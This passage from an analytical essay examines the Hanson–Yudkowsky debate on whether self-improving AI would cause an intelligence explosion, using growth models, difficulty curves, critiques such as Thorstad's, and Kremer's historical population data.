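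This answers the examples, but it relies on a clear division between the rules and what they produce. Another reader questioned that division, since a computer stores programs as data and a person can learn a new skill by watching someone else. Yudkowsky had conceded that the line between an AI's algorithms and its knowledge is blurred in theory, though he thought people could often draw it in practice. It may be better to draw the line by what can be copied. People can pass on what they know but not an unusually gifted brain's ability to learn, whereas an AI that found a better way to learn could give it to every copy of itself.

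To test Tyler's view that people and their machines improve as one system, Yudkowsky imagined suddenly changing the machines. In his example, Intel's engineers in 2008 have to use computers from 1998, or they receive computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that reveal nothing about how to build them. Chips were then doubling in power about every eighteen months. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would become nineteen months with the older computers and seventeen with the newer ones. If better computers greatly sped up chip design, the effect would be far larger.

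He then supposed, much as Solomonoff had in 1985, that the engineers were themselves software running on Intel's chips. If they received chips six doublings ahead of their own, they would think 64 times as fast, and progress would speed up 64-fold as seen from outside. He concluded that running on a computer is very different from using one.

Yudkowsky's figures for Intel are guesses, and he invited anyone who worked there to correct him. Hanson objected that he had given no rule for how large an effect must be before a loop counts as strong. That is a fair complaint, but the test is still useful because it turns an argument about words into a question of degree. Tyler is right that people and their tools form one system, though Yudkowsky is probably right that the feedback through the tools was weak in chip design in 2008. That doesn't mean it is weak everywhere. An AI company might slow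 down a great deal if its engineers had to go back to the models of two years ago.

A third reader asked about people editing the genes that build their brains, which would reach the protected level and so ought to count by Yudkowsky's own criterion. Yudkowsky replied that the returns would be slow, because nobody understands how genes shape brains, brains are messy to start from, and each generation takes eighteen years to grow up. He thought that a generation with an average IQ of 140 would change society almost beyond imagining but would still not amount to an intelligence explosion. This partly concedes the objection, because it means that reaching the protected level is only one of several conditions for an intelligence explosion.

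Tyler also argued that brains had been shaping brains all along through sexual selection, because people chose mates partly for their minds. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a cavewoman who falls in love with a man because she foresees that a slight mutation in his visual cortex, useless in itself, will make better mutations possible later. Nobody chooses a partner that way, so mate choice changes which traits evolution favours without adding foresight to evolution.

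### Sex, science and Hanson's test

Yudkowsky concedes that the meta level has changed a few times. Sexual reproduction added gene recombination to mutation, and cells and DNA also changed how natural selection works. Writing and science similarly changed how human thought works. He says that after each such change "everything proceeds faster from there". As evidence of their power, he notes that biologists organize the whole history of life around the few that occurred.

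Hanson saw a way to test this. If Yudkowsky is right, the largest accelerations in history should have come with natural selection itself and with human culture. The next largest should have come with cells, sex, writing and science, and everything else should have mattered less. Hanson compared this ranking with a list of the main events in the early fossil record:

- the first cells, 3.8 billion years ago
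- bacteria that form filaments, 3.5 billion
- cells with nuclei, 1.8 billion
- sexual reproduction among them, 1.1 billion
- animals, 0.6 billion

At most two of the five are among Yudkowsky's meta-level changes. The fossil record is poor, as Hanson said, so this is weak evidence either way.

Hanson was more confident about recent history. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farming, so writing can hardly have caused it. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before the Industrial Revolution without achieving much. He guessed that the decisive change was the growth of networks of specialists, which became possible once the economy was large and dense enough.

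Yudkowsky answered that population and output are poor measures of how well a process is searching. If a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy each day, it will replace the old kind. But prey that could support 1,100 of the old wolves can support only 1,000 of the new ones, so the population falls even though evolution has produced a better hunter. He suggested instead measuring how quickly new adaptations replace old ones.

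The wolves are a good reason to distrust population figures as a measure of evolutionary progress. But if history is too muddled to count against Yudkowsky's theory, it can't support the theory either, and he had cited the importance of sex and science as evidence for it. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that a future meta-level change would speed things up if past speed-ups did not come from such changes. He also said he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect his ideas to. Yudkowsky replied that he needed a close fit to the data only for precise forecasts, and that he was asking a much broader question. That is a reasonable reply about the direction of change, but a weaker defence of his claim that a smooth, moderate acceleration is very unlikely, because that claim depends on how steeply returns diminish.

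### Which description to trust

By this point, Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about how to choose a description of an event that has never happened. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson rejected the idea that he was relying on superficial resemblances while Yudkowsky looked at deep causes. He argued that every description leaves out some details, and that which details matter depends on the purpose. You need a hammer's length and the weight of its head to work out how hard it strikes, but its texture and colour to judge it as a wall decoration. A hammer and a mask may be alike as decorations, but that similarity doesn't help you work out how heavy they are to carry.

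Hanson preferred to analyze the arrival of machine minds using the concepts that economists use to study innovation and growth. In those terms, a self-improving AI is a mostly independent system whose abilities depend mainly on what it knows, and whose growth speeds up when a new channel for growth opens. Thousands of researchers had tested such concepts on other systems over several decades, whereas Yudkowsky had developed most of his concepts himself and few others had adopted them. Hanson later added that because new theories are far too easy to invent, people should test them on familiar things before applying them to distant ones.

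Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that people should first ask why a category has the members it has. Someone could predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock because other people who drank it died, or because a chemical in hemlock stops nerves from controlling muscles. The second reason would justify the prediction even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock before. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was reasoning in the first way, and that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the word "singularity" came close to assuming the conclusion.

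He said precedents do work well when the new case has the same causes as the old ones, and that people who ignore them are usually too optimistic. In 2008, he would not have bet against chips continuing to improve at the same rate until 2015. But that rate depended on engineers who think at human speed, so he would not extend the trend to a world where engineers think a million times faster. There he would predict only that progress would speed up, not by how much.

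Their disagreement was narrower than this suggests. Hanson saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth eras would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky could not think of a past case in which the two methods had clashed, so neither man could point to a record of successes.

Yudkowsky also asked how an observer could have applied Hanson's rule to the arrival of human intelligence, using only concepts that could have been tested beforehand. Hanson accepted that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to apply it well. The rule can therefore fail to predict the most important event in the record, though a causal approach might have failed too. Yudkowsky said that even if he had watched the first self-copying molecule form, he might not have imagined that it would lead to birds and people.

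Farming shows how much the choice of description matters. In Hanson's account, foragers slowly learned to manage plants and animals until they knew enough to live off the land around one place. The economy then began to grow much faster, and this was one of the jumps on which Hanson based his forecast.

In Yudkowsky's account, evolution had given people language and the ability to plan, so they could work out that seeds sown now would be food in six months, and could tell their children. Some regions went from supporting well-fed foragers to supporting a hundred times as many badly fed farmers. Tax collectors took the surplus, which supported governments, cities and specialists, and people in the cities invented writing. Farming, in this account, sped up progress by multiplying the number of brains and letting some people specialize. The brains themselves did not improve, and may have worked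 slightly worse on a poor diet.

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's accounts agree on most of the facts, including that farming came before writing, but they support different inferences about AI. Hanson's gives the ratio between one growth rate and the next, but no way to tell whether the next transition belongs in the series. Yudkowsky's suggests when farming is a good precedent, though it gives no figure. A company that runs a million copies of one unchanging AI is doing roughly what farming did, since it adds more minds of the same design. Past transitions are then a fair guide even on Yudkowsky's account, although the copies would arrive much faster than children do. But farming has no counterpart to an AI improving the design of its successors. AI companies can run more copies and improve the design at the same time, so the precedent may hold for some of their progress and fail for the rest.

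Yudkowsky's method is therefore much more reliable for deciding when to stop trusting a trend than for predicting what will happen instead. A later critic makes a similar complaint in *3rd discussion*, notes on an exchange with Yudkowsky. The critic argues that Yudkowsky relied on one powerful abstraction, overlooked how messy it becomes when applied to the real world, and so expected a dramatic jump that would leave people little time to learn and prepare.

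### A dispute about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that disputes of this kind are typical of the whole debate about AI's future. They say that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mainly about the history of technology, not about the technology itself. They sort the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are worthless or not worth the effort.

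In their view, the camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we could recognize it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly make predictions, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stall. They think the last answer depends on how quickly innovations arrive compared with the bottlenecks they have to overcome. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster and stays steady if the two keep pace. If innovations come faster, each makes the next one easier, and the result is a singularity.

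Their examples show how easily people find their favourite curve in the past. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal output, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that each technology levels off but the succession of technologies grows exponentially. His critic Theodore Modis thinks the succession will level off too. Modis has fitted many levelling curves, and in 2005 he used one to forecast that internet use would settle at around 72%, but it is now about 92% in the United States.

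The argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky supports Fisher and Severini's main claim, since the two men agree about much of the technology and still read history differently. But it doesn't fit the two camps, because both men expect AI to transform society and so both are transformationalists. Fisher and Severini also say that anyone who believes human-level AI is on the horizon has to argue that the historical process stays much the same and that technology keeps growing exponentially. Yudkowsky argues almost the opposite, calling the steady improvement of chips a red herring and basing his forecast on a break with the past.

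Fisher and Severini conclude that these questions may never be fully answerable. They may be right about the course of technology over centuries, but parts of the dispute are much easier to investigate. Yudkowsky had to guess what would happen if Intel's engineers switched to older or newer computers, but an AI company can give some of its researchers an older model, or none, and measure how much they slow down.

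## Mathematical models of improvement that feeds on itself

Feedback changes the shape of a growth curve as well as its speed, so equations can make the argument about self-improvement more precise. Yudkowsky's simplest equations give an AI that works on its own design a feedback loop that farmers and scientists lacked. But in economists' equations for technical progress, humanity had a similar loop for most of its history and then lost it.

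### The reinvested bond

In "Sustained Strong Recursion", a December 2008 post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected debate, Yudkowsky imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After hearing about compound interest, the friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 too. Total earnings after t years rise from $100,000 × t to $100,500 × t, so they still grow linearly, even though using past earnings to raise future earnings sounds recursive.

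The friend's wealth grows exponentially only if the friend keeps reinvesting. If the friend has $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and puts 80% of the interest into more bonds, the holding grows by 4% a year and reaches about $711,000 after fifty years. Yudkowsky expresses this mathematically by replacing y = F(t), where y depends only on elapsed time, with dy/dt = F(y), where the rate of increase depends on the current value of y. This turns a straight line into an exponential curve, and an exponential curve into one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

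Yudkowsky suggests testing the strength of a feedback loop by adding resources and seeing how the growth rate changes. A $10,000 windfall makes no lasting difference to someone who buys one $100 bond every year regardless. Someone who invests half of any windfall will earn more every year from then on. Someone who invests 0.1% also has a feedback loop, but one so weak that any stronger process would outgrow it.

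This is the test he applied to Intel's engineers. The mathematics becomes more interesting when the engineers are themselves software.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

Chip power doubled about every eighteen months up to 2008. That pace might depend on calendar time or on the time engineers spend thinking and experimenting. Nobody can tell which while engineers think at a constant speed, but Yudkowsky finds the second more plausible because the engineers' work, rather than the passage of time, causes the improvement.

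If the engineers run on their own chips, the two descriptions give very different predictions. Under the second, each doubling halves the time needed for the next, as in Solomonoff's example, so the doublings take 18 months, 9, 4.5 and so on, for a total of 36 months. This assumes the engineers move to new chips only after each full doubling. If they upgraded continuously, as in the equation dy/dt = F(y), the chips' speed would reach infinity after about 26 months.

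Yudkowsky also allows for setbacks. Suppose human engineers would have got stuck in 2020 and taken ten years to find the next breakthrough. If the software engineers started at human speed in 2008, they would be thinking 256 times as fast by the time they reached the same obstacle, and would do those ten years of work in about two weeks.

He says the scenario is "not the tiniest bit realistic". It requires robots, sensors and factories that speed up along with the engineers. The engineers also get faster but never smarter, so the scenario leaves out what he considers the important part of an intelligence explosion.

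### Flatline, foom or something in between

The 36-month total also requires every doubling to take the same amount of research. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so suppose each doubling takes k times as much research as the one before. Since the engineers think twice as fast after each doubling, each one takes k/2 times as long as the last. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 18 months.

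| k | Second doubling takes | First ten doublings take | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 3 years | Infinite after 3 years |
| 1.5 | 13.5 months | 5.7 years | Infinite after 6 years |
| 1.9 | 17.1 months | 12 years | Infinite after 30 years |
| 2 | 18 months | 15 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 2.1 | 18.9 months | 19 years | Slower than exponential |
| 2.5 | 22.5 months | 50 years | Slower than exponential |
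| 4 | 36 months | About 1,500 years | Growth in a straight line |

When k is below 2, the doublings get shorter and their total never exceeds 36/(2 − k) months. When k is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed. When k is above 2, chip power rises as a fixed power of time (a power law), which is roughly the cube for k = 2.5.

Yudkowsky expected progress in a self-improving AI either to die out quickly or to explode. The table gives some support for this view, since only one exact value of k produces steady exponential growth forever. But with k near that value, growth takes a very long time to diverge noticeably from an exponential. Ten doublings, which make chips about a thousand times as powerful, take 12 years with k at 1.9 and 19 years with k at 2.1, and growth stays close to exponential throughout both periods.

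Values of k above 2 don't produce a flatline either, because growth slows but never stops. To show that the middle of the table is unlikely, Yudkowsky would need a reason to expect k to be far from 2.

There is also no reason for k to stay the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models how AI research feeds on itself, allows for a period of self-amplification that ends once research becomes too difficult. An AI could go through several quick doublings while k was low and then slow down for decades, so people could take it for either runaway growth or stagnation, depending on when they looked.

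### Hanson's objections

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was using "recursive" in two ways. One meaning is that growth accelerates, but then nobody can call a system recursive until they know how it grows. The other is that several things help one another grow, which is true of many systems, but their growth may not accelerate. Hanson was right that a loop does not guarantee accelerating growth, because every row of the table describes a loop and growth accelerates only in the first three.

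Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither. He was describing a difference between two versions of a system, such as Intel with human engineers and Intel with engineers who run on its chips. He also agreed that most AIs would not take off, and said that a process that feeds on itself could get stuck for a billion years.

Yudkowsky had described the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who built tools for his own team, as "not recursive enough". Hanson then asked how this could be so if recursion was simply present or absent. Yudkowsky answered by comparing Engelbart's tools to bonds that paid too little interest to buy many more. This is a good answer, but it makes recursion a matter of degree, so Yudkowsky needed to estimate how strong it would be in an AI.

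Hanson also complained that the model left out factors that appear in even the simplest models of economic growth, such as the number of researchers. Adding that number changes the comparison with human history a great deal.

### The loop in human history

Economists often describe technical progress with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, called the law of motion for ideas:

dA/dt = c Lᵃ Aᵇ

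Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent a is usually less than 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. The exponent b measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If b is below 1, ideas get harder to find, meaning that constant percentage growth takes more and more research.

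The result depends on what happens to L. The table uses a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, which are illustrations and not estimates.

| Number of researchers | Growth of ideas | Time for ideas to double |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to A | Hyperbolic | 16% shorter each time |
| Rises by 1% a year, whatever happens to A | Exponential | Settles at about 46 years |
| Stays the same | Slower than exponential | 41% longer each time |

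The first row roughly describes most of human history. Better farming methods fed more people, some of whom came up with further improvements, so L rose along with A. Substituting L = A into the equation gives dA/dt = c Aᵃ⁺ᵇ, and growth is hyperbolic when a + b > 1. Ideas can therefore get harder to find while growth speeds up, as long as the number of people looking for them rises fast enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population size over the last million years.

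Falling birth rates broke this loop. Once people in richer countries began to have fewer children, better technology no longer led to more people, and L stopped rising with A. The number of researchers kept growing for a while because countries trained a larger share of their people to do research. That share cannot pass 100%, so with a stable population the bottom row of the table eventually applies.

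Yudkowsky's claim that farmers and scientists could not reinvest their gains in better brains is still true, but for thousands of years those gains increased the number of people who could make further improvements. This feedback loop was slow because each round required a generation of children to grow up.

### What AI would restore and what it would add

For an AI company, L can be its computing power multiplied by how efficiently its AI systems use it. If the company halves the computation needed to run a system, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips. When the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, the equation is the same as the one for the farming population, including the condition that a and b add up to more than 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop as AI systems expanding the workforce that builds better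 AI systems.

AI would therefore restore the loop that falling birth rates broke, and the loop would run much faster. Even a human population growing by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. A company might spend months developing more efficient software, but it could double its AI workforce as soon as the software was installed.

More copies don't bring proportionally faster research, however. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test for an explosion, which is whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. It warns that limits on how much work can happen in parallel could delay an explosion. Human history is a fairly good guide to this problem because humanity also gained researchers by adding people. It gives much less guidance about researchers who think faster, because it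 has no examples of them.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that faster or larger minds are worth more than extra minds, and that better-designed minds are worth most of all. He points out that a fast processor can imitate several slow ones working in parallel, but several slow ones can't always do the work of a fast one. He therefore thought Hanson's forecasts were bound to be too low, since in Hanson's models the economy copied human-like minds but never improved them. Hanson replied that every model has to leave out important things, and that leaving something out doesn't imply that it is small.

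AI would add better-designed minds to the loop that has driven human progress, and this addition is the part the equations capture least. Ord notes that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it a kind of lower bound, because the AI systems could also spend their time making themselves smarter. The bound holds only if the model is right about the returns to research.

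### Difficulty curves

Yudkowsky once asked Ray Kurzweil about a chart in which chips kept improving at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. He thinks the steady trend came from two separate factors, the difficulty of designing each new generation of chips, which he calls the difficulty curve, and the speed of human engineers. Faster engineers should then produce faster progress, unless chips happened to become much harder to design just when AI took over the research.

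He says that any smooth difficulty curve that would prevent an explosion among engineers who run on their own chips will also wrongly imply that human engineers should have made much slower progress than they did.

The data on chips support him. Growth avoids blowing up only if k is at least 2, which means that research effort would have had to at least double with every doubling in chip power. Chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so effort would have had to grow at least two-million-fold. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites an estimate that it grew only eighteenfold, which gives a k of about 1.15.

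This calculation counts only research effort and leaves out the factories, which became far more expensive over the same period. It also applies to chips rather than to intelligence. Still, it shows that research can get harder for forty years and remain well below the difficulty that would prevent an explosion.

Yudkowsky also lists growth records that follow very different curves and warns against choosing whichever curve looks most like AI. He wants people to write down models of how effort turns into progress, so that they can reject any that conflicts with a record.

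Yudkowsky compares the problem to one in economics. For years, governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Robert Lucas pointed out that this relationship depended on the central bank trying to keep inflation moderate. Once the bank stopped trying, employers and workers changed their expectations and the relationship shifted. Yudkowsky thinks growth trends produced by human minds could shift in the same way once other minds do the work.

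The opposing lesson, from psychology, is that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by remembering when they finished last year than by imagining this year's shopping in detail. Hanson relies on that lesson when he compares AI with earlier jumps in growth. Yudkowsky replies that people who compare AI with the past choose different precedents and get different answers. His own models have a similar weakness, since people can also choose different difficulty curves. Data can rule out some curves, but there is little data on minds that improve their own design.

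### The time each round takes

Most of these equations assume that an improvement starts to help with the next one immediately. In practice, engineers have to train a model or build a chip before they can use it. Ord calls the length of one cycle of improvement the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

In one model, A starts at 1 and increases by A² in each unit of time. If improvements feed back continuously, A reaches infinity after one unit. If they feed back only at the end of each unit, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but A remains finite at every step.

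To reach infinity by a given date, a process must complete infinitely many rounds of improvement before then. The rounds must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite, as they do if each takes half as long as the last. The size of each improvement matters surprisingly little, as long as the improvements add up to infinity. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shorten the rounds indefinitely, so he expects the fastest realistic growth to be faster than exponential but not to reach infinity in finite time.

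Suppose Yudkowsky's engineers spend a tenth of their first 18 months on construction and waiting that faster thinking cannot shorten, and that every later doubling requires the same minimum time. If the doublings are equally difficult, the first five take 18, 9.9, 5.9, 3.8 and 2.8 months, and no later one takes less than 1.8. Growth then settles into an exponential of about a hundredfold a year instead of reaching infinity after three years.

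Ord considers it plausible that AI progress will be exponential at first, while people do the research, and then accelerate as AI takes over and shortens each round of improvement. It would then become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit. The first part of this path closely resembles Hanson's picture of history, in which long periods of steady growth alternate with short transitions to a faster rate. A strong feedback loop like the one Yudkowsky described could therefore produce the kind of curve Hanson expected.

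The new growth rate would depend on how short a round of improvement can be, which we can't infer from past transitions. Ord's examples range from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software tools around it, to decades, for a new way of manufacturing chips. He expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they change only a small part of the system.

### Loops that depend on one another

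AI research involves several connected feedback loops. Better software helps people design chips, better chips speed up software research, and a richer economy can pay for more of both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that raise one another's productivity. In this model, growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

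Links between software and chips can make progress accelerate even if neither field would accelerate on its own. Suppose each doubling in software quality leads to 0.7 further doublings in software and 0.4 in chips, and each doubling in chips leads to 0.7 further doublings in chips and 0.4 in software. Either field alone would slow down, because each doubling would lead to less than one more. With the links, a doubling in both fields leads to 1.1 further doublings in each, so progress accelerates.

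In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. A singularity may therefore require little automation outside software, but Ord's argument about generation times is a good reason not to take the infinite endpoint literally.

Trammell and Korinek, in a review of economic models of advanced AI, find that automating all production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this growth but might not cause it alone. This fits Hanson's forecast, which did not depend on machines redesigning themselves.

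Connections between loops also affect who benefits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes a research community that can amplify its own progress even when no single organization can, provided that organizations share their improvements. If AI works this way, a secretive company like Hanson's imaginary UberTool would have trouble starting an explosion by itself. It could still use other people's published work while hiding its own, so the gains might not spread evenly even if everyone else shared.

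The AI loop is weaker than the old human one in one respect. Most children could grow up to do the same work as their parents, whereas a new copy of an AI can do only what the original can. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each unit of computing power. A model with only one number for research ability implies that enough first-year computer science students would match one of the world's best AI researchers, which Tadepalli considers implausible.

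In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the company must spread a fixed amount of computing power over more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates how many times each one doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. For an explosion, both figures must stay above one.

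The estimate is 3.45 for capability (plausible range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new systems, so it covers only whether AI can replace researchers' thinking.

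### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad argues that nobody has justified the growth rates an intelligence explosion would need. He is criticizing a strong version of the idea, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says a claim this extraordinary needs exceptionally strong evidence.

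He compares it with forecasts of world population. A 1960 model treated population growth as hyperbolic and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The failed prediction is a good warning against extending a curve without asking what produces it. But population growth slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children, well before they ran out of food or space. That doesn't tell us whether AI companies will choose to stop adding AI researchers, and they have strong commercial reasons not to.

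Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, for machines as well as people. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. He adds that even a small decline in productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

But the supply of research would also compound. Thorstad's figure for chips implies a k of 1.15, so the eleventh doubling takes four times as much research as the first. By then, though, the engineers in Yudkowsky's scenario think roughly a thousand times as fast as they did at the start. Rising difficulty prevents an explosion only if it outpaces this increase. In drug research, no such increase offset the rising difficulty, because new drugs don't make researchers much faster. Thorstad is right that machine researchers would face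 the problem too, but he doesn't show that it is severe enough in AI to prevent acceleration.

His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. This is exact for a fixed sequence of steps, but in research people can sometimes replace slow work with more of the fast kind. Tadepalli uses an estimate of how easily they can do so, which implies that automating nine-tenths of research tasks could multiply research output by up to about 370, if AI labour were unlimited and every human researcher moved to the remaining tenth. That limit is much higher than ten, but it would rise only as AI learned to do more of the remaining tasks.

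Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Almost everyone who models explosions agrees that growth must stop somewhere, but they disagree about how much room is left. Yudkowsky calculates that physics would allow a mind to think at least a million times faster than a human brain, which leaves room for about twenty doublings in speed. His calculation doesn't show how quickly anyone could build such hardware, and Thorstad doubts that people can make mining, construction and power generation thousands of times more efficient overnight.

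His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess, Go and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Whether improvement counts as linear, however, depends on the scale. Ord points out that Elo chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds exponentially. Ord's argument weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it also poses a problem for anyone who says that intelligence will grow exponentially, because they too have to say what they are measuring. The test for reaching infinity depends less on the choice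 of scale, since a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same moment.

Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He said that a small difference in ability determined whether someone designed a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. High returns at one point don't show that returns will stay high over many rounds of improvement.

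Ord argues from the mathematics that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve, because slow growth at one stage can be followed by much faster growth later. He would still count high returns as some evidence for an explosion and low returns as some evidence against it. He also suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report how long their training cycles take, since a loop can't speed up indefinitely unless those cycles keep getting shorter.

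## Population and output over the long run

Ord's warning that a limited stretch of data can't settle the shape of a whole curve applies to human history too, though the historical record is very long. The human population has grown from perhaps 125,000 a million years ago to about eight billion. If its growth rate rose steadily with its size, past growth was something like the hyperbolic process in the equations. If the growth rate instead jumped a few times and otherwise held steady, history looks more like Hanson's series of eras. Economists have fitted both patterns to largely the same data.

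### Where the numbers come from

Population figures for dates as early as 5000 BC are estimates. Most of the long series rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). Its estimates from about 200 BC onwards draw mainly on written records such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates, McEvedy and Jones used archaeology and anthropology. They admitted that these figures were hypothetical, but added that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted in Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). For dates before 10,000 BC, economists have often used three estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960.

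World output is population multiplied by income per person. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated incomes back to the year 1. For earlier periods, researchers assume that most people lived near subsistence, which Maddison put at $400 a year in 1990 prices. On that assumption, four million people in 10,000 BC produced $1.6 billion, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Estimates of output before 1800 mostly reflect estimates of population.

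The studies also share their sources. DeLong (1998) built a million-year output series on Kremer's population figures, Hanson used DeLong's series with a few changes, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plotted it again. When these studies agree, they provide much less confirmation than independent measurements would. DeLong noticed that nearly all the population estimates he could find were close together, and warned that this "does not mean that the estimates are correct".

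The table gives average growth rates from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, with the doubling times they imply.

| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | Under 0.00073% | Over 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | About 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | About 950 years |
| 1960 to 1970 | 2.0% | About 34 years |

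Even very large errors in the early population estimates would not change the finding that growth sped up with farming. In Kremer's figures, the population grew about fourfold between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC. If it actually grew sixteenfold, it still took 47,500 years to double, on average.

The rise in the growth rate after AD 1 is much less certain. Kremer puts the population in that year at 170 million, but his appendix includes a rival estimate of 300 million. If only that figure is changed, the population doubled about every 1,600 years before AD 1 and every 1,850 years after it, so growth slowed slightly. An error of this size is quite possible, since Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses error margins of 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

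### More people, more ideas

Kremer attributes the acceleration to the feedback loop between population and ideas, which ended when birth rates fell. Discovering an idea takes the same effort however many people use it, so if each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. If the population also grows until everyone is back near subsistence, its growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic case r = 2 of the basic growth equation.

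To test this, Kremer compared population with its growth rate over 37 periods from a million years ago to 1990. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to the origin. Three other sets of population estimates gave similar results. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates when every period counted equally, but the recent periods dominated that result because they had by far the largest populations and growth rates. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the figure fell to 62%.

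Kremer considered whether bad data could have produced the pattern. Random errors would tend to hide it, because underestimating the population at one date makes growth from that date look too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. A greater danger is that historians filled gaps in their evidence with their own theory. Kremer thought McEvedy and Jones expected population to jump after a major invention and then level off, which would have biased their estimates against his model.

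He also found evidence that doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut most of the contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. The table gives his figures for about 1500, just after Columbus.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
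|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

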